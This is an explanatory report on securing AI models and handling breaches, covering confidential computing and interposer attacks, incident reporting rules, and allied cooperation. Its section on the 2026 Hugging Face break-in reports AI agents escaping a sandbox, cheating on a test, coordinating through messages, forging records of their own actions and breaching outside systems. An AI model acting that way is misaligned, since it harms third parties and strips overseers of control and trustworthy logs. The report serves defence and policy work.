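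Gekker and colleagues call the proposed device a secure weight module. It would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions for an attacker to exploit. The weights would be stored in memory that the manufacturer or developer could write only once, separate from the memory for questions and answers. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets. Their experts ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities.

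Such a module would be much harder to build than a device that only protects keys, because it would have to contain a powerful AI processor. Gekker and colleagues want it to run less than 10 per cent slower than normal. They cite estimates from leading firms that protection against physical tampering by states will take 18 months to four years to develop. If work began in July 2026, when they published their agenda, this protection would be ready between January 2028 and July 2030. Combining it with the rest of the module could take longer.

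Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months. That target looks ambitious if it depends on the module. Their draft concentrates on work that developers must start years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs, so a developer that waited for evidence of an attack by a leading state would start too late.

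The module also would not prevent customers from copying some of the model's abilities through distillation, or patient records from leaking in its answers.

### How confidential computing works

Until such modules exist, confidential computing is the closest substitute that developers can buy. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it was an important next step, although it was not yet ready for everyday use with AI processors. On a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processors, as Asad and Grunseid describe, it works roughly like this:

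1. The main processor creates a protected virtual machine, a self-contained computer within the server, and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never receives. The graphics processors start in a confidential mode, with encrypted connections to the main processor and to each other.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. This hash is called the measurement, and any change to the software changes it.
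3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, and the graphics processor provides a report of its own. This is the attestation.
4. The model's developer checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the software it approved.
5. If everything matches, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights to the protected machine.

If this works, an intruder who takes over the host's ordinary software finds only encrypted memory. But attestation proves only which code the machine loaded, not whether that code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer on AMD's version. An approved program with a flaw that made it output another patient's claim would still pass every check. RAND therefore wants the protected machine to run only audited code that can return the model's answers but never the weights.

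Customers must also trust the chip maker, because the whole process depends on its software and signing keys. The system is designed to withstand attacks by the cloud company through the server software it runs, but it relies on the same company to guard the building.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have tested that trust with an interposer, a device that fits between a server's memory modules and their slots. They published several attacks on confidential computing between late 2025 and September 2026, some of which worked without access to the building.

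| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | An interposer on a server with older DDR4 memory | Extract secrets that Intel's SGX system protects, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | An interposer on a server with newer DDR5 memory | Extract secrets from Intel and AMD systems, and defeat Nvidia's attestation |
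| Diversion (July 2026) | A compromised machine to receive the connection | Receive data that a customer meant for a genuine server |
| DDRop (September 2026) | An interposer and control of the server's software | Make a protected machine use old data, and forge Intel attestation |
| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the server's software | Read and change memory that AMD's system protects, and forge attestation |

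TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result while the key stays the same. An attacker who watches the memory can learn to recognise particular results and work out secrets from them. Hobbyists can build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also affects AI processors, because Nvidia's system relies on the protected virtual machine to verify the graphics processor.

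The attackers in *TEE.fail* only observe the memory, but the later attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) interferes with it. The researchers built a small, cheap board that makes the memory discard new data. The old data remains and still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot detect the loss. They used this to switch one of Intel's protected machines into a debugging mode and forge its attestation. The board runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install, which makes it more practical than earlier equipment. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker also needs control of the server.

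Chip makers do not promise that their products will stop attacks of this kind. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), kept the position it had already taken on WireTap and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to encryption circuits inside the processor, so a software update would not be enough to fix them.

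The chip makers reasonably argue that a guarded data centre makes it hard to install such a device, but their argument is much weaker if the attacker works there or if a state can compel the host to cooperate. RAND's SL4 requires confidential computing that resists physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial products, including Nvidia's Blackwell, exclude such attacks from their threat models. A developer therefore cannot meet SL4 simply by turning on confidential computing.

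*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs no physical device, so guards do not help against it. An attacker who controls the server's software can redirect data inside an AMD processor, so that the processor operates as if it had set up its memory protections when it has not. This is more serious for the ministry than an interposer, because the main reason to use confidential computing is to keep out an intruder who has taken over the host's software.

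The July finding, from research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, concerns the connection between customer and server (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). Attestation checks what software a server runs but not where the server is, so an attacker can let the customer verify a genuine server and then receive the customer's data on a different machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The problem affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other products.

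Together, these findings further weaken the argument from guarded buildings. An attacker who extracts an attestation key from a server in their own home may be able to make that server look genuine to a customer anywhere. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a server should also vouch for it, so that a valid signature from the chip is not enough by itself.

Confidential computing is still worth using. It prevents many people and programs from reading the weights or the ministry's prompts, and makes an attacker do considerably more work. But the ministry should treat it as one layer of defence and continue to limit what it sends.

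### What developers claim

The leading developers all support confidential computing, but they have committed themselves to different things. Gekker and colleagues summarise three of their positions.

| Developer | Position on confidential computing | What that shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Has called for extending it to AI processors | It wants the technology |
| Anthropic | Has co-published a paper on running models this way | It has worked on a design |
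| Google DeepMind | Specifies it for the highest-risk models in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's safety policy | It has set a condition for some models |

None of these positions shows that a customer's requests run on protected hardware today. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working on this with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. The ministry would need to ask whether the service it buys is part of that work.

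A list of technologies also doesn't show which attackers a developer expects to stop. Anthropic was clearer in 2025, when it said its new protections for model weights were for non-state attackers, which in RAND's terms leaves out OC4 and OC5. A customer worried about foreign intelligence services should ask every supplier which of RAND's attacker classes its defences are meant to withstand, and whether that includes insiders.

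Outside estimates from the time suggest that the exclusion was realistic. In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun some SL4 measures and others were well behind. Thiergart talks to the developers' security teams and co-leads the group that wrote the draft SL5 standard, but this was a personal impression from May 2025, and developers may have improved since.

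Better evidence would come from independent tests. Gekker and colleagues find that auditors have no agreed method for checking whether an AI developer meets a security standard. Companies can hire testers who imitate criminal groups and some state attackers, but no commercial team can fully imitate an OC5 operation. Gekker and colleagues want governments to run some of these tests using what they know about real attackers. They also recommend more commercial testing, a service that some of them sell.

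In September 2026, six companies promised to have their controls checked. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company that trains and deploys leading models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
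- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Its controls focus on dangerous abilities and on models that break into other systems. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models well without testing whether a thief could steal the weights or an employee could read a customer's prompts. The ministry should ask what the auditor tested before relying on the audit.

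### What the health ministry can enforce

Like most organisations that use AI, the ministry did not build its model. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* introduces advice for such organisations. The NSA published the advice in 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice has three aims, and the ministry can achieve only part of each by itself.

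| Aim of the guidance | What the ministry can enforce | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Improve confidentiality, integrity and availability | Hardware keys for clerks, a credential that reads one claim at a time, a way to process claims when the assistant is down | Who can reach the weights and prompts at the developer and the host |
| Deal with known vulnerabilities | Prompt updates to its own search tool and computers | How quickly the developer and host repair their systems |
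| Protect against, detect and respond to attacks | Its own logs, alerts for unusual searches, cancelling the assistant's credential | Whether the other companies notice an intruder and keep complete logs |

The ministry's strongest controls are those on its own database. If the database returns only one claim per request and limits requests per hour, an attacker who steals the assistant's credential cannot download everything at once. These limits work against criminals, states and dishonest employees of the cloud company. They do not protect the claims that clerks legitimately send to Europe, where the ministry depends on the host.

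The ministry can reduce that dependence by requiring attestation before its software sends a claim, although attestation has the weaknesses already described. It can also use the contract to require the supplier to warn it promptly of security flaws, share audit results and list everyone who may read its prompts. If a breach still happens, the contract gives the ministry grounds to demand information and compensation. A small clinic that bought the same assistant would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

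Most of the same agencies added detail in *AI Data Security* in May 2025, and the G7 added more in May 2026 with its recommended list of components for AI systems. The ministry could use the G7 list to see which protections its supplier claims to have, but it would need an audit to find out whether they work.

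## What should an organisation do when an AI system is breached?

Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and recovering from a security breach. Most steps are the same for an AI system as for other software, but some depend on records of what the model read and did, and some losses are permanent. Suppose someone steals the credential that the health ministry's assistant uses to search patient claims.

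### A stolen credential at the health ministry

Suppose a thief uses the assistant's credential to send the claims database 200 requests an hour at two in the morning, when no clerk is working. A simple alert for unusual hours would catch this. A thief who waited until nine would be harder to detect, because the assistant's searches vary with whatever the clerks ask. The ministry could then compare the database's log with its log of prompts. Each search should follow a clerk's question, so a search without one probably came from the thief. If the attacker had instead steered the assistant with a planted document, every search would have a matching question, but some would retrieve claims unrelated to it. The ministry can only make these comparisons if it was recording prompts and the assistant's actions before the attack.

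To contain the theft, the ministry cancels the credential, which also stops the clerks from using the assistant. The ministry should decide in advance who may cancel it at night and how clerks will look up claims until the assistant is restored. At 200 claims an hour, a thief who started at 2 a.m. could read 1,400 claims before the office opened at 9 a.m. An agent may also have started other tasks or obtained further credentials that keep working after the ministry cancels the original one, so the ministry needs a list of everything the agent can start or reach.

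Before engineers rebuild any machine, they should copy its logs to a place the attacker cannot reach. For an AI system, the evidence includes the prompts, the passages the assistant retrieved, the commands it ran, its standing instructions and the exact version of the model. Investigators can't rely on repeating the prompts to reproduce what happened, because a model may answer differently each time and the developer may have replaced it with a newer version.

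The investigators then have to find out how the thief got the credential. It may have been in a badly protected file, or a malicious software package may have copied it. If the ministry issues a new credential before it knows, the thief may steal that one too.

The ministry should tell its supplier and the cloud host at once, since they may hold evidence or have other customers at risk. Australia's data breach law gives a federal ministry up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. If serious harm is likely, the ministry must tell the privacy regulator and the affected patients as soon as practicable. A good log would show which 1,400 claims the thief read. Without one, the ministry might have to warn every patient in the database.

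To restore the service, the ministry repairs the weakness, issues a credential with narrower permissions and watches the assistant more closely for a while. These steps are enough if the thief took only a credential.

If the investigation shows that someone poisoned the model, clean servers and new credentials won't fix it, because the fault is in the weights. The developer can go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in training, as long as it was saved before the poisoned data arrived. If the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of each week and the poison entered in the fifth week of a 12-week training run, eight weeks of training would have to be repeated. If nobody knows when the poison arrived, the developer may have to clean the data and restart training from the beginning.

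If someone has stolen a model's weights, the developer can close the route the thief used and replace any keys stored with the weights, but the thief still has a working copy of the model. The thief can test attacks on that copy in private until one succeeds, then use the successful attack against the live service. The developer may therefore have to replace the live model even though it still works normally.

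### Reporting to CISA

A breach may be part of a wider campaign, so reporting it to a national cyber agency can help other victims as well as the organisation itself. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how AI developers and users can report voluntarily through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA programme that brings together companies, US agencies and foreign partners. The ministry's American developer could report through the JCDC, and organisations outside the programme can report by email.

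CISA's checklist covers ordinary breach information, such as how the victim detected the attack, which internet addresses the attacker used and how confident the victim is. It also asks for details specific to AI:

- the model's name, version, source and stage of development
- any agents or outside platforms in use
- the external systems that the model could reach
- a hostile prompt and the model's response, if the attack used one
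- any fix that involved going back to an earlier version of the model

Few victims could answer all of this on the first day, and CISA accepts incomplete reports. Its staff sort the reports, check and analyse them, remove identifying details and add information from other sources. They may then warn other victims, help disrupt the attacker's infrastructure or publish an alert. CISA's fact sheet on the playbook sets no deadline for these steps, so an organisation under attack should not wait for a reply before acting.

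An organisation that shares information can limit how widely recipients pass it on by using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that cyber agencies use worldwide.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
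| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The ministry might label an unrepaired flaw in its search tool AMBER+STRICT and the thief's internet addresses GREEN, so that other health agencies could block those addresses. No software enforces the labels, so they work only if recipients respect them.

Companies may also hesitate to report because they fear lawsuits or regulators. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts reports that meet its conditions from freedom of information requests, protects trade secrets and legal privilege in them, and bars regulators from using them for enforcement. It also protects companies from liability for sharing through the official process. However, it covers only signs of a cyber threat and measures against one. An attacker's internet address would qualify, but a general account of how a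 model misbehaved might not. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November, so a company should check that the protections are in force before relying on them.

CISA tested these arrangements with government, industry and international participants before it published the playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises in which participants talked through an invented attack. They explored what companies and governments could usefully share and where their response plans fell short. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the playbook.

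CISA planned to update the playbook periodically. The January 2025 version leaves out AI safety topics such as risks to human life, and its checklist has no separate entry for the full record of an agent's actions. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how important such a record can be.

### Legal deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". For these models, deadlines of two and five days come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, although the law firm BCLP attributes them to the Act itself. The Commission considers the Code's chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) relevant only to a small number of developers.

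| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary |
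| EU NIS2 directive | Important organisations, including cloud companies, to a national authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National laws were due by October 2024, but many countries were late |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
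| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains the one-year gap between the AI Act's rules and their enforcement as a grace period for developers. The limits in the Code can also start before the cause is certain. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a developer must report within two days even if it only has reason to suspect that its model disrupted critical infrastructure.

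Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, the ministry's developer and the European cloud host both learn that someone has copied the model's weights from the host's data centre. If the theft counts as a significant incident under NIS2, the host must send a warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the developer has signed the Code, which counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, it has until Saturday to tell the AI Office.

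California's deadline might not apply, because SB 53 covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A developer could have its best model stolen without having to report it under that part of the law. New York's law would not yet be in force.

These rules mainly cover reporting breaches to governments. The ministry should therefore set its own deadline in its contract for being told of a breach, such as 24 hours after the developer or host suspects one.

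### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and many agents that were stuck on these looked for ways to cheat.

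The main events show several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get internet access through a server that supplies them with software. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
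| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. They take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
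| 19 July | An alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI leads it to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they are investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

On 5 July the responders did much of what the ministry should do after a theft. They contained the damage, kept evidence and replaced the credentials. But they treated the server as the problem and did not deal with the agents' behaviour, so the attacks resumed within days. An OpenAI team had already seen the message board in May, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognise its significance.

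According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the attack with a language model that sorts security alerts. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). It also repaired the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day.

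Hugging Face used AI to work out what the agents had done, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. The ministry could prepare by testing a model it can run itself before an incident or arranging access to a provider's model for security work.

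On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's enquiry to 16 July.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own stores. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two security teams connected their findings quickly because they compared evidence directly.

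OpenAI then rebuilt the affected systems and restricted its research network. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every model in the research model's family and locked away the weights, but on 29 July they found and shut down another copy still in use. A developer can't contain a model reliably unless it has a complete list of the copies and where they run.

### What the disclosures and logs left uncertain

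Hugging Face published its account three days after it cut off the agents, while it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's announcement followed five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Early disclosure helped others look for signs of the same attack, but some early explanations changed. OpenAI (2026) first said the agents wanted test solutions from Hugging Face. A week later, it added that they had also used four accounts on four other services. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,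 2026), concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also looked for ways to forge the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained a successful forgery, such as a record of one command when the agent had run another. OpenAI says none of the forgery attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. The two findings may refer to different records, but investigators should not rely on a transcript that the agent could alter. The ministry should record its assistant's actions on a separate system, including every search that reaches the database.

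The outside investigation had important limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, made heavy use of AI agents that were often unreliable, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment and said that any other removal important to their conclusions was noted in the text. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so the public account of why staff missed the warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents that also check whether a developer's planned repairs deal with the cause.

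OpenAI has now expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule might have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but detecting a known attack in old records is easier than detecting an unfamiliar one as it happens.

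### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

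Events before July partly support the state's case. On 26 May, agents in a different test used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's later reconstruction does not show how much its staff knew at the time, which affects whether they could have foreseen the July attack. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

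California is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants the court to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the company and its foundation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could therefore matter much more than the penalties.

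Other states have put pressure on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never intended to release.

### Does EU law cover a research test?

That distinction could decide the case in Europe. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the Anthropic inquiry concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring because it found the documents they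 had volunteered insufficient.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so that researchers can experiment without meeting all the rules for a finished product. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* describes a similar exception for models used only for research or testing before release. OpenAI's internal research model seems to fit the exclusion, since OpenAI never planned to sell it.

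The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI already offered GPT-5.6 to customers, though the test version had reduced safeguards. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face's live systems, but the agents attacked those systems. If the exclusion still applied, the EU's rules for AI models would not cover some of the most dangerous work a developer does, although ordinary laws against hacking might.

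The timing may also limit what the Commission can do. The AI Act's rules for these models applied in July, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

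## How is allied cooperation on incidents supposed to reduce the risk?

If someone breached the ministry's assistant, no single government could see all the evidence or order every company involved to act. Attackers also reuse their tools, so a warning about a break-in at a German data centre could give a Canadian hospital time to prepare.

### Four ways cooperation could reduce harm

Allied governments publish common guidance to raise defences before an attack. A developer that sells in several countries can then meet one set of expectations, and a small customer can demand protections that it could not have designed itself. This reduces risk only if the guidance covers the attack that comes and organisations follow it, which many don't. The NCSC found in November 2026 that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the agent-driven attacks it had seen, so the victims' main problem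 was probably not a lack of advice.

Governments also share warnings, so that a second country can block what hit the first. A warning helps only if it contains something the recipient can use, such as an internet address or a description of a flaw, the attacker uses the same thing again, and the warning arrives in time. Suppose a group attacks one organisation a day for 20 days. The first victim takes three days to notice, its government takes two days to approve a warning, and organisations elsewhere take one day to act on it. The warning could protect up to 14 of the 20, but none if AI agents attacked them all in one afternoon.

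Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The security company Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind such attacks by an average of seven days. A warning is therefore more useful if it also explains how to protect systems without a patch, for example by disconnecting the vulnerable service.

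Joint action could contain a breach that crosses borders. A German company might need to disconnect a server, an American one to replace its keys and an Australian ministry to cancel a credential, all before the intruder notices and moves elsewhere. This works only if someone in each country has the legal power to act and the harm can still be stopped. In the earlier example, a thief sending out 1 gigabyte of compressed weights a day would need 143 days, so allies could spend a week coordinating and still prevent most of the theft. At 100 gigabytes a day, the thief would have a full copy in a day and a half, and the allies could not undo the theft after that.

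When allies jointly name the state behind an attack, they hope to deter further attacks. Suppose stealing a model would save the thief $78 million, the figure RAND cites for training GPT-4, and carries a 10 per cent chance of public exposure. The penalty would have to exceed $780 million for the expected loss to outweigh the saving. If allies pooled their evidence and raised the chance of exposure to 30 per cent, a penalty of more than $260 million would be enough. Joint attribution therefore deters if it makes exposure more likely or the penalty larger, and the attacker believes that it does. A statement with no penalty behind it may do a state very little harm. Joint attribution also would not deter an AI agent that breaks out of a test with no hostile person directing it.

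### Which channels are operational

Allies have many forums for cybersecurity, but only some of them can do anything while a breach is under way.

| Channel | Who takes part | Use during a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Cyber agencies of the five countries | Operational: exchange warnings and publish joint alerts |
| Five Country Ministerial | Home affairs, interior and security ministers of the same countries | Declares intent |
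| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Cyber agencies of the G7 countries, with the EU | Declares intent and coordinates policy |
| EU network of response teams | National response teams and CERT-EU | Operational: exchange technical details and help each other |
| EU-CyCLONe | National authorities for cyber crises | Operational, but only for very large incidents |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Private security companies under contract | Operational: send specialists when an eligible authority asks |
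| US clearinghouse, Gold Eagle | US agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators | Operational for software flaws, but not for live incidents |
| AI information-sharing centre (AI-ISAC) | AI companies and US agencies | Planned |

### The Five Eyes agencies and ministers

In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of six agencies warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Two of the signatories were American, from CISA and the NSA, and each of the other countries had one. They urged business leaders to:

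- limit access to systems and their connections to the outside
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates
- tighten controls on who can log in
- prepare for breaches and practise their response

The statement is about attackers who use AI. It does not mention stolen weights, poisoned training data or prompt injection. Its closest reference to them is a warning that new flaws will emerge as AI systems evolve. Its five measures would still help protect a model, because a thief who cannot reach the server cannot copy the weights. But a developer could follow all five and still train on poisoned data. The joint technical guidance of 2024 and 2025 deals with AI models much more directly.

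The agency heads called the way they share threat information "critical to our collective security". They did not announce a new channel, a deadline for warnings or a duty to warn each other. The agencies already exchange information every day, but mostly in secret, so outsiders cannot judge from a public statement how quickly a warning would reach the health ministry.

Two months later, the countries' security ministers met in Sydney and committed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", partly to strengthen cybersecurity (Five Country Ministerial, 2026). This access could improve defences if national agencies could test a powerful model before attackers had a comparable one. The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might warrant more government scrutiny. They were mainly concerned with what people could do with AI, and their text does not cover protecting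 models from theft.

Each country had run its own exercises for an AI emergency, and the ministers shared the lessons. A joint exercise would have been a better test of cooperation, because Australian and American officials who practise separately don't find out whether their counterparts can be reached at night or are allowed to share what they know. The ministers promised to "deter, detect and respond" to hostile states, but did not agree on how they would jointly decide whom to blame for a cyberattack or what penalty would follow.

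### The G7 declaration

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which met in Paris on 27 May, came closer to addressing the ministry's problem. One of its four priorities was a shared understanding of cybersecurity risks "from and to" advanced AI. The risks to AI systems include model poisoning, compromised software suppliers and the theft of sensitive data. The group did not mention model weights by name, although the theft of sensitive data could be read to include them.

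The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group mostly proposed standards and guidance, including the list of components for AI systems that it had published earlier that month. It also recommended concentrating on patches for the most critical flaws. These measures could strengthen defences before an attack, but they would not help a developer while its model was being stolen. ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group* describes the group's work as a way to coordinate public policy.

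The G7 is still useful because it brings Germany, France, Italy and Japan together with three of the Five Eyes countries. If they all adopted the same standard for securing models, developers would have a stronger reason to meet it than if only one country did. The European Commission (2026) welcomed the declaration in June. The working group planned to finish its work for the year at a second meeting in the autumn, before the United States took over the presidency for 2027. Whether the AI work continues will depend partly on how much the US government wants it to.

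### The EU's response teams and crisis network

The EU has gone further than the G7 in writing cooperation into law. Under the NIS2 directive, each member state has at least one computer security incident response team. These teams and CERT-EU form a network to exchange technical details, ask each other for help and discuss a joint response. ENISA runs the network's secretariat. If a significant incident affects more than one member state, the national authority that receives the victim's report must inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay.

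EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, connects the officials who manage national cyber crises. It builds a shared picture of the incident and advises political leaders, while the response teams work on the technical problem. It focuses on large-scale incidents, which NIS2 defines as incidents that cause more disruption than one member state can handle or that significantly affect at least two.

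That definition suits ransomware that closes hospitals in several countries better than it suits the quiet theft of a model. Copying the weights from a German data centre might be one of the year's most serious thefts, but it would cause no disruption until the thief used the model, perhaps months later. Germany could still alert the other response teams, and its crisis officials could raise the case, but they would have a weaker legal reason to treat it as a crisis.

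The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, provides for national and cross-border centres that detect threats and share what they find. It also sets up an emergency mechanism, which includes the Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private companies that can help respond to serious incidents. ENISA can review major incidents and recommend improvements. These measures apply to cyberattacks in general, so the companies in the reserve may not have specialists who can tell whether someone has poisoned a model.

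The host could not call on the reserve directly, so Germany's authorities would have to request help on its behalf. Australia cannot use the reserve, because countries outside the EU are eligible only if they have joined the EU's Digital Europe funding programme on terms that include it. The health ministry could therefore benefit from specialists sent to the German data centre, but could not ask for any to be sent to Canberra.

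The EU can also impose sanctions on people and organisations behind cyberattacks, so joint attribution may lead to penalties. But every member state has to agree to the sanctions, which means a single government can block them.

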